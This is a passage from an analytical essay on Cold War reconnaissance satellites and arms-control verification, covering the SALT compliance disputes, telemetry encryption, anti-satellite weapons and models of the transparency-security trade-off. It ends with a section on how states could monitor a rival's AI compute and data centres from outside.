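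Washington replied that the shelters were meant to protect fresh concrete and welding work from the weather, not to hide anything. The Soviets objected that satellites could not see through them, whatever their purpose. Both sides could cite the treaty's phrase "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", with the Americans stressing the intention and the Soviets the effect. The exemption for current practices did little to help the Americans, because the large shelters were new. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the senators that the shelters were the only "legitimate and real" Soviet concern.

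Kissinger's instructions show that in January 1975 Ford was already willing to give up the shelters if the Soviets helped to resolve the American complaints, but the two sides made no such exchange. In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, but the Soviets said they still obstructed verification. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, six years after the first complaint, and the SALT II treaty then barred both sides from covering their silos with shelters that impeded verification.

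In early 1977 the Americans also noticed a large net over a test launcher at a Soviet missile range. They argued that it could hide an illegal enlargement of the silo. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but they took the net down. The Americans handled the dispute over their shelters in the same way, changing their practice without conceding the legal point.

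### The other SCC cases

Graybeal counted eight American complaints in the SCC's first years, and the Soviets brought several too. The Pentagon paper and the State Department report describe how the main complaints ended.

| Complaint | When and by whom | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos, potentially about 150, that might hold missiles | US, 1973; in the SCC from 1975 | The Soviets said the silos were launch-control centres. American analysts came to agree, and Washington closed the case in 1977. |
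| Soviet SS-19 missile, about 50 percent larger in volume than the one it replaced | US, 1975 | The Soviets had never accepted the American definition of a "heavy" missile. Negotiators agreed on one in SALT II. |
| SA-5 air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles | US, February 1975 | The Soviets denied testing it for missile defence. The activity stopped, and Washington closed the case in April. |
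| 177 obsolete American missile launchers not fully dismantled | USSR, February 1975 | The Americans supplied data showing that nobody could reactivate them quickly. Discussion ended in mid-1975. |
| New Soviet ABM radar on Kamchatka | US, December 1975 | Both sides agreed that Kamchatka was a test range, where the treaty allowed such radars. |
| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time | USSR admitted it in 1976 | The Soviets finished the work and held back new missile submarines until they had done so. |

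The SCC was good at establishing facts and getting easy corrections, but it could not supply a limit that the negotiators had failed to agree on, as the SS-19 case showed. It could also be too slow. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviets had run more than a dozen of the disputed SA-5 radar tests, enough to collect the data they wanted, before Washington complained. The Pentagon paper that Connor forwarded called the tests the one debatable exception to a record without clear violations, because the Soviets had other radars that could have done the permitted work.

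Perry had warned that a state could complain only if it was willing to reveal what it knew. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising an issue, and he cited the SA-5 as an example of how to raise one safely. He was defending an institution he had helped to run, but the list of cases supports him. He also thought privacy helped, because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous photograph before anyone outside declared the agreements broken. The Soviets valued privacy too, and complained in the SCC about American press leaks in 1975 and again in 1978, after Washington published a report on compliance.

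The commission depended on governments that wanted to settle disputes quietly. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that its role shrank sharply during President Ronald Reagan's first term, from 1981 to 1985, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

### Encrypted missile tests

The telemetry from a missile test includes measurements such as fuel flow, engine pressure and acceleration. Analysts who record it can calculate things that a photograph cannot show. For example, they can divide an engine's thrust by the acceleration it produces to find the mass it is pushing. If a final stage has a thrust of 200,000 newtons and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the stage and its payload together have a mass of 5,000 kilograms. Subtracting the mass of the stage gives the mass of the payload.

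Outsiders can pick up an encrypted radio signal but can't read the measurements in it. Radars can still track the missile and the objects it releases, but they reveal much less about its engines and weight than the measurements would. This mattered for SALT II, which distinguished light missiles from heavy ones partly by throw-weight, roughly the combined weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.

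The Soviet SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, shows why access to telemetry mattered. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded some of the missile's telemetry and came to believe that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it might have reached the United States. The State Department found no evidence of such a conversion and was confident of detecting the long-range tests it would require.

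The Interim Agreement did not mention telemetry. The State Department held that encryption would have violated the agreement if it had impeded verification, but that it had not. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, turned this position into a rule. Each side could transmit its test data as it wished, including in encrypted form, but could not deliberately deny the other side data if this impeded verification of the treaty.

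To enforce this rule, a government had to argue that it needed information it could not read. The other side could ask which measurements it needed and why, and any answer would reveal something about what the complaining government's receivers could collect. Graybeal called this a "slippery slope". He still preferred the vague wording to a list of protected channels because it revealed less and let Washington object to new practices, although it also allowed Moscow to deny that its encryption impeded anything.

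The Senate never voted on SALT II, though both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986. Soviet encryption continued, and in January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that it violated the Soviet commitment. A list of alleged violations in the CIA's files includes encryption as a form of deliberate concealment. The dispute ended only with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. The treaty required both sides to broadcast their telemetry and exchange recordings, and it banned encryption with limited exceptions. Because the ban no longer depended on whether encryption impeded verification, neither government had to explain which data it needed.

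### Fires mistaken for lasers

In October and November 1975, a US early-warning satellite, built to detect the heat of missile launches, picked up several intense events in the Soviet Union. Officials briefly feared that the Soviets were shining lasers at the satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had forecast this kind of non-physical interference in 1970.

After studying the events, American analysts attributed them to large fires at breaks in Soviet natural gas pipelines. The satellite could still detect missile launches, and Washington did not take the matter to the SCC. The Heritage Foundation repeated a trade magazine's report that the energy had been 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire, and that weather satellites had found no natural source for it. The official explanation did not address these figures, so some doubt remains. But the same report placed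 the sources away from any known Soviet test facility, which is at least as much evidence against lasers as against fires. If Washington had acted on its first suspicion, it might have mistaken pipeline fires for an attack on a warning satellite and accused Moscow.

### Weapons against satellites

The Soviet anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) was a small satellite that entered an orbit close to its target's, caught up after one or two circuits of the Earth and exploded nearby, spraying the target with fragments. The Soviets first intercepted a target this way in 1968 and kept testing until December 1971. They may have paused to avoid disturbing SALT, and they resumed in February 1976. They tested it only on their own satellites. The United States kept nuclear-armed Thor missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific for use against satellites from 1964 to 1975, although a nuclear explosion in space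 could have damaged its own satellites too.

Both powers had anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons when they promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's national technical means. If owning such a weapon had counted as interference, both would have been in breach on the day they signed. In February 1978 the State Department took the view that the agreements did not ban developing an ASAT, but did ban using one against American national technical means, which had not happened. The Heritage Foundation replied that the development alone should worry Washington. This was a reasonable military judgement, since a government cannot rely on satellites it may lose in a crisis. But it was an argument for a new agreement, because the existing clause prohibited interference and did not mention the equipment that could cause it.

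Two days before he left office in January 1977, Ford ordered the development of a new American anti-satellite weapon. Carter continued the work but also sought a ban. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The Soviets wanted to remain free to act against satellites used for "hostile" acts, reviving their old distinction between lawful and unlawful uses of space. They also wanted to restrict the American space shuttle because it could approach and seize satellites. American officials disagreed about whether to stop testing before they had matched the Soviet weapon. The talks did not resume after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

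A ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons would also have been hard to verify. Hiding a few interceptors would have mattered far more than hiding a few missile silos, because the United States had so few photographic satellites in orbit at the time that a few interceptors could have destroyed most of them.

The Soviets last tested their interceptor in 1982, and in 1983 they promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. On 13 September 1985 an American F-15 launched a missile that destroyed an ageing American research satellite about 345 miles up. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets refrained, and the Reagan administration cancelled the weapon in 1988. Both powers were again restraining themselves without a treaty.

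No public evidence shows that either side attacked the other's satellites during the Cold War. One reason, according to the simple game set out earlier, is that an attacker risked losing its own view of the rival. Another is that a government could hide its activities instead. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so it could put a roof over a secret project or stop work when one passed. In the game, hiding things reduced *c*, the loss from being seen, without incurring *k*, the penalty for interfering. The tents and shelters that the two sides argued over may therefore have helped keep the satellites safe.

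An attack would also have achieved little in peacetime. The owner could launch a replacement, and the Soviet interceptor could not reach the high orbits of the American warning satellites. Above all, attacking a warning satellite would have been extremely dangerous, since its owner might have assumed that missiles were about to follow. These reasons for restraint would have been weaker in a war between the superpowers, when disabling the enemy's satellites would have been far more useful, and no one can tell from the record whether the restraint would have lasted.

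### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. This one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. These measurements appear in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains American instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty. A satellite could check compliance because the negotiators had based the rule on a radar's position and direction.

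The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the 1972 agreements allowed. Photographs could not show its purpose, so the Americans inferred it from the radar's design and location. The radar resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, and the angle of its face suited it to watching the horizon, where missiles would appear. It also filled a large gap in the Soviet warning network. It was badly placed for tracking objects in space, because it would seldom see satellites in medium or high orbits and could not follow those launched from California on their first orbit.

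American officials pressed the issue for years, including in talks between the president and the Soviet general secretary. By 1988 they could see that construction had slowed, but they wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations. They refused to give up American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England in exchange. They warned that no new strategic arms treaty was possible while the radar stood, and that the United States might declare a material breach, which could justify suspending its own obligations. On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets later dismantled it.

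The admission came six years after the discovery, but the delay did limited military harm because the radar never went into service and the Americans could watch its progress throughout. By the standard of adequate verification, the satellites had given enough warning. But detecting the radar could not make Moscow act, and the remedy came only when a new Soviet leadership wanted better relations and further treaties.

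Visiting a site did not necessarily settle such arguments faster. In December 1987 American officials visited a site near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, where the Soviets had moved parts of two types of ABM radar. The equipment was not operational, but the Americans considered its presence a violation and were still demanding its destruction the following year.

### From not hiding to showing

Until 1987, the agreements only specified what each side must not hide. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also required the Soviets to display some missiles for satellites. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile with a similar first stage, so American negotiators worried that the Soviets might hide SS-20s among SS-25s. Up to six times a year, the United States could name an SS-25 base. Within six hours, the Soviets had to open the roofs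 of its launcher garages and move the missiles into the open, then leave them there until 12 hours after the request.

This arrangement could last no more than three years, and the treaty also provided for on-site inspections. START extended open display to heavy bombers. New START, signed in 2010, relied more on inspections and notifications. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they exchanged about 2,000 notifications annually, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

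All these treaties repeated the 1972 promise not to interfere with national technical means. In 2010 Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed the agreements that contained this promise to warn the Senate about the consequences of rejecting New START. Most of those agreements have since ended or never took effect.

| Agreement with a non-interference clause | Status in 2026 |
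|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended in 2002, after the United States withdrew |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Apparently still in force |
| SALT II (1979) | Never in force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Russia withdrew in 2023 |
| START (1991) | Expired in 2009 |
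| START II (1993) | Never in force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Never in force |
| New START (2010) | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

### What protects the satellites now

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It took effect on 11 December 1990 and renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before a term ends. The latest term ended in December 2025. Neither the United States nor Russia has publicly announced such a notice, so the treaty should now run until December 2030. A companion 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which Krepon does not list, has a similar clause and should also still apply.

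The European Leadership Network concludes that the prohibition on interference disappeared with New START, which is close to the truth in practice but slightly too strong as a matter of law. The surviving clauses protect monitoring of compliance with limits on nuclear explosions, which is done mainly with seismometers. They would not protect a satellite counting missile silos if read as narrowly as Harris read the 1972 articles. A government would have a weaker excuse for destroying a satellite that also watched a nuclear test site.

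Some broader rules remain, but none replaces a specific promise to leave reconnaissance satellites alone. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful uses of space. A 1971 agreement also requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if there is a risk of nuclear war.

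While New START lasted, its clause gave each government some confidence that the other was not attacking its warning systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that without the clause, analysts who find during a crisis that a warning satellite has gone blind could more easily suspect that an attack has begun. They might also have less time than analysts had in 1975 to find an innocent cause, such as the pipelines.

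In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main numerical limits for another year without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no reply before the treaty expired. The offer as worded covered the limits on weapons, so accepting it would not have preserved the non-interference clause. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way. Twelve days later, a senior State Department official quoted in RFE/RL's *New START* denied that the two governments had an informal agreement to keep to the limits. The protection of American and Russian satellites again depends mostly on tacit acceptance, as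 it did before 1972.

### Opening the silos to satellites

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published three months before New START expired, proposes restoring the promise and building on the INF Treaty's displays. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and verify everything by satellite. The proposal takes Russia's refusal to admit inspectors as given, much as the SALT negotiators did with the Soviet Union's.

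Under the proposed "cooperative technical means", one side would choose a silo or a submarine in port, and the other would open the silo doors or submarine hatches for a satellite to pass over during an agreed period. Each side could make a limited number of requests a year, and the inspected side could cover parts that the agreement did not concern. Each side could also mark its mobile launchers and bombers with codes readable from space. To show how many warheads a missile carried, a side could expose the re-entry vehicles that hold them. A satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real warheads.

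Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres can show the inside of an open silo, but in one image of a submarine's open missile tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether they were seeing missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can take sharper pictures. An American image of an Iranian launch site that Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimetres. However, a government can publish commercial images as evidence without revealing what its own satellites can see. This would ease the problem that officials faced whenever they prepared a complaint for the SCC.

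Satellites seem able to detect large violations even without this help. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Small violations are harder to detect, and Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first detect them less reliably than inspections would. They suggest that a political understanding could replace a treaty, since it would not need a ratification vote and other nuclear states, such as China, could join more easily. But it would also be easier to abandon, and it could work only while each side was willing to open its silos when asked.

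## When a state can afford to be watched

A government that opens a silo for a passing satellite helps to prove that it has no more missiles than it promised, but also confirms the missile's location to its rival. In this transparency-security trade-off, information that proves compliance may also help a rival attack or outcompete the state observed. American officials recognized the problem as early as 1951, when a CIA report noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets fewer chances to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

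### A floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote that report in explaining why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Two governments could in principle settle on the same balance of power without the expense of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments seldom do this because they don't want to admit inspectors, who would learn more than whether the government was cheating. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

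In the model, one state may arm while a rival watches it. In each round the two bargain over whatever they dispute, and the first state may then try to build a new weapon in secret, which costs money and may fail. The watcher can stop bargaining at any time and attack, or begin its own arms build-up. The first state also chooses whether to be closed or open to monitoring. If it is closed, the watcher relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. If it is open, the watcher detects cheating more often but may also learn things that would help it in a war.

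A deal holds only if cheating does not pay. Let *S* be the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Let *G* be the gain from having the weapon rather than being punished for seeking it, *a* the cost of a round of secret work, and *p* the chance that the round produces the weapon. Let *t* be the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded, and *d*, as in the earlier game, the weight a state puts on the next round. The state will comply if

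*d*[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *a*.

The left side is the reward that a cheating state expects to lose, either because the watcher catches it or because the finished weapon gives it away. The right side is what it expects to gain, less the cost. Solving for *t* gives the lowest rate of detection that can support a deal:

*t* ≥ [(*dpG* − *a*)/(*dS*) − *p*]/(1 − *p*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *a* is 1. The watcher then needs a 27 percent chance of detecting each round of secret work if *G* is 45, and a 54 percent chance if *G* is 70. More decisive weapons therefore require closer monitoring. By the same logic, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

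A deal needs at least this minimum of monitoring, but the watched state's security limits how much it can allow. If inspectors would learn enough to make the watcher prefer attacking to keeping the deal, the watched state will foresee this and refuse to admit them. A deal is possible when each increase in access reveals little of military use, because the limit is then above the minimum. If access reveals a great deal, the limit falls below the minimum and no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

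Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, each side would learn of the other's cheating at once and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed.

They apply the argument to Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Intelligence gathered from outside could not establish whether the programmes had stopped, since Iraq had already managed to hide much of its nuclear work and most of its biological programme. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which could conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in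 the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime. In Washington, senior officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

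The evidence explains well why Iraq kept inspectors away from those sites. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the two governments would have avoided war had there been no trade-off, is harder to accept. Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and a government that wanted him gone might not have been satisfied even if inspectors had found nothing.

### Watching without permission

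Satellites allowed the superpowers to make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which neither side admits inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check it. Moscow refused, and some American officials privately thought Soviet inspectors would be just as unwelcome in the United States. SALT I contained similar limits but no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites, which by then gave Washington enough confidence in Soviet compliance without Soviet help. The negotiators had also moved from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could count.

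Their theory implies that a treaty of this kind avoids the trade-off because it adds little to what each side can already see. This helps explain the 1972 agreements but not the ten years of tolerance before them. The satellites were photographing Soviet weaknesses with or without a treaty, and Soviet leaders had to decide whether they could tolerate that.

### The missile gap

Fear of Soviet strength had made some Americans consider attacking first. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) recounts that Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, urged the president to consider a first strike. After Sputnik, politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, which they called a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy repeated this warning in his 1960 campaign.

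Corona's photographs did much to end the scare. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet launchers able to hit the United States to between 10 and 25. The United States had more missiles than that, and far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union. In 1967 President Johnson said that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, "because tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". He added that earlier guesses had been far too high and that the country had built things it did not need.

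Muszyński-Sulima concludes that such knowledge made it easier for the superpowers to live together. That was true for Washington, but the same photographs showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles while pressing the West to leave Berlin. In his October 1961 speech, Gilpatric said that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used, and after that Khrushchev could no longer expect the bluff to work.

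Knowing how few missiles the Soviets had also made an American attack easier to imagine. On 5 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff outlined a small surprise strike on Soviet nuclear forces as an alternative to the existing plan for an all-out attack. The smaller strike could work only if those forces were small and the planners knew where they were. Kennedy did not adopt it.

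### Photographs as target lists

Satellites helped nuclear planners by finding bases that nobody in the West had known about and by correcting the positions of known ones. A missile flies to a set of coordinates, so if a map puts an airfield a mile from its true position, even a perfectly accurate missile will miss by a mile. Western maps of the Soviet Union were poor enough to make such errors a real obstacle. Strategic Air Command, which had long wanted better reconnaissance for targeting, received Corona's pictures.

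A top-secret paper written for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 judged that the Soviets objected to inspectors mainly for military reasons, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and improve American chances of destroying Soviet weapons before they could be used. By then, American satellites were already collecting such information without that access.

### How Moscow could bear it

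Satellite photographs endanger a state most when it has only a few missiles and an attacker can easily destroy them. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood above ground, where a nuclear explosion some distance away could wreck them. During the 1960s the Soviets built many more and put most of them in hardened silos, far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two. An attacker who knew where the silos were then still needed a very accurate warhead for each one. Missile submarines gave further protection, since satellites could photograph them in port but not follow them under water.

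In May 1972, the United States could know where almost every Soviet silo was and still expect devastating retaliation. If an American attack had destroyed 90 percent of the intercontinental missile launchers that the Soviet Union had or was building, about 160 would have survived, more than six times the highest estimate of the entire force in September 1961. Soviet submarines would have added to that.

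These forces explain why tolerance lasted and why Moscow could write it into a treaty, but most of them came too late to explain how it began. In 1962, when Khrushchev told the American ambassador about his own satellite photographs, the Soviet long-range force was still small and vulnerable. His government probably dropped its UN clause the following year to get an agreement on space law, not because it felt safe. It already had some protection, though, because its hundreds of shorter-range missiles could have destroyed cities in Western Europe.

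Being seen to be behind also alarmed Soviet leaders and gave them a strong reason to catch up. In 1962 they sent missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly to make up for a shortage of long-range ones, and they spent the rest of the decade building up their forces at home. They were comfortable tolerating the satellites only after this expensive build-up, so the case is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that monitoring alone will restrain a race.

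### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, argue that spy satellites make war less likely, even though their photographs can supply targets. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they point out that a human spy usually becomes useless once the other side identifies him, whereas a satellite works almost as well when everybody knows about it. An attacker who knows that the intended victim can see an army gathering cannot count on surprise and may prefer to negotiate. The victim also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

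They tested the idea on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, using disputes that caused heavy casualties. In their Good Authority summary, they report that governments with reconnaissance satellites were "significantly less likely" to suffer a large-scale attack. The result held after they accounted for alliances, national power and the distance between countries. The summary does not give the size of the reduction. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and the effect can be small or large.

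It is hard to show that the satellites caused the difference. The first three countries to operate them, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons, and few governments want to launch a large attack on a nuclear power. Controlling for national power removes only part of this problem. A country's satellites also count in every pair that includes it, so thousands of observations may reflect the experience of a few unusual states. Another bias may work in the opposite direction, because governments that expect an attack have more reason to buy satellites.

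The finding also concerns countries that own satellites, so it is evidence that watching others makes a state safer. A country might be less safe if a rival watches it and it cannot watch back. The superpowers watched each other, which fits the more hopeful reading that mutual monitoring makes both sides safer, but they were the only such pair for most of the period.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a hard case for the theory. Early and Gartzke had written the month before that satellites had taken away Russia's chance of surprise and might make President Vladimir Putin reconsider. They also noted that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Satellites showed the whole build-up, and Putin attacked anyway. Ukraine had depended mainly on foreign and commercial images, so it was not a typical satellite power, and a single war cannot overturn a finding about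 probabilities. But the invasion shows that losing the chance of surprise does not always deter an attacker.

### Missile silos and biological laboratories

How much a state reveals by being watched depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two relevant features. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. When the two look alike, detecting a violation takes better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. The second is integration, or how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing will see many others. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, poor distinguishability raises the minimum monitoring needed to detect a violation, and high integration lowers the maximum a state can accept.

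Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses their contrast between missile silos and biotechnology to explain the difference.

| | Missile silo | Biological laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be civilian? | Hardly | Yes: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon |
| What a satellite shows | Position, size and number | A building |
| What an inspector would have to examine | Little, if the limit is on launchers | Equipment, materials and records |
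| What else the inspector might learn | Some details of the missile and its base | Commercial processes and defensive research |

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but still has no standing international system of verification. The technology is partly why, but Daley notes that governments also argued about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The disputes over confidentiality and biodefence were themselves about what inspectors would see. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the United States rejected the chance to establish routine inspections in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biodefence work, even after it discovered how large the secret Soviet programme had been.

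Vaynman and Volpe rated modern weapons technologies on both features and report that the record of arms control supports their theory. The ratings involve judgement, and knowing which treaties succeeded may bias a researcher towards rating the weapons they limited as distinguishable. Vaynman and Volpe published their code book, so others can check the ratings. The two features also depend on what a treaty limits, as the SALT negotiators found when they turned from launchers to warheads. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between silos and laboratories.

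### Better sensors

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better monitoring technology can help a state detect more violations but can also make agreements harder to reach. She still expects small, cheap satellites to help, because they collect more pictures from outside a country's borders and the country is exposed to them whether or not it signs a treaty. Like Morić and Korda, she also values commercial pictures as evidence that a government can publish.

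For sensors that need the watched state's permission, she asks whether that state can limit what they collect and confirm that the limits hold, which she calls demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but cannot stop him from looking around or check what he remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution is easier to accept. The INF Treaty gave the Americans a sensor at the gate of a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type, without revealing the permitted one's technical details.

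Drones do badly on this test because they can change course and their owners keep their capabilities secret. Using artificial intelligence to analyze what the sensors collect adds another difficulty. Governments once had a fair idea of which facts they needed to hide, but if a rival's software can combine each detail with thousands of others, they can no longer be sure which details are harmless. The rival could reassure them by explaining how its software works, but that would reveal its own secrets.

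Better tools for hiding also have mixed effects. They make violations easier to conceal, so a deal needs more monitoring. But they also let a state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, which makes inspection safer to accept. Vaynman thinks most new methods of concealment will do both, so it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

Vaynman is optimistic about satellites because a treaty does not change what they can see. But better satellites may make a state less willing to tolerate them, as the National Reconnaissance Office feared in 1970. Vaynman expects more frequent pictures and automated analysis to help governments track mobile missiles, which would make limits on those missiles easier to check. Tracking would also make the missiles easier to destroy, and a state that relies on them for retaliation might then see the satellites as part of an attack.

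### When being watched is bearable

No government needs all of the following conditions, and Moscow began to tolerate satellites before it had most of them. Each makes being watched easier to bear:

- **The state can survive being seen.** Its rival may know where its forces are and still be unable to destroy enough of them to escape retaliation.
- **The evidence of compliance reveals little else.** The limited item looks different from permitted ones, and an observer can check it without seeing more valuable secrets.
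- **The state knows roughly what its rival can see.** It can then protect what matters most, and a sudden improvement in the rival's sensors does not alarm it.
- **It gets something in return.** It has a useful view of its rival, or an agreement that it values more than the secrets it gives up.
- **Exposure does not force it to react.** Its leaders can ignore the watching without public humiliation, and being seen to be behind does not push them into a race or invite an attack.

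## What can be seen of a rival's AI development without its permission

How much exposure a government has to tolerate depends on what its rival can see. An outsider looking at AI development can see mainly buildings and the machinery around them.

Developers make a modern AI model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. This process, called a training run, can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used, measured in chips or operations. The most powerful models in 2024 had each taken about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The chips sit in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them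 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined speed.

### Eight means

Wasil and colleagues list five methods that a state can use without its rival's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call all five "national technical means", which stretches the treaty term to include informers and bank records. A better name is "unilateral monitoring", which means watching a rival by one's own means, without its permission or help. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds intercepted communications and openly available information, both of which states can use to check nuclear agreements.

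| Means | What it can show | Does the watcher enter the rival's territory or networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, size, construction and power equipment | No |
| Heat | Whether a site is running | No, if a satellite measures it |
| Electricity use | How hard a site is working | Usually, unless the figures are public |
| Trade and customs records | Imports of chips and chip-making machines | No, if exporters keep the records |
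| Financial data | Spending and major buyers | No, for published accounts and the watcher's own banks |
| Published research and hiring | Methods, results and sometimes hardware | No |
| Insiders | Purpose, plans and results | It needs a source inside, who may come forward unasked |
| Interception and intrusion | Potentially anything | Interception can work from outside, but intrusion enters networks |

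### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what a data centre looks like in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The main hall is a very large building, usually with a flat, pale roof. Power may arrive through a substation, an open lot of transformers and metal frames. Backup generators stand in rows near the hall, and the cooling units have large fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

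One of the study's two cases is a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image taken the day before the announcement supported the claim. Though its resolution was only ten metres, it showed disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and builders were still working on them in late May. What looked like steel framing neared completion only around August.

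Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study concedes. It was also too optimistic about its opening date, promising to start operating by the third quarter of 2025 but then, in April, moving completion of the first phase to December 2026. The images were good enough to correct a company's account of its progress, although Khazna was advertising the site and had no reason to hide it.

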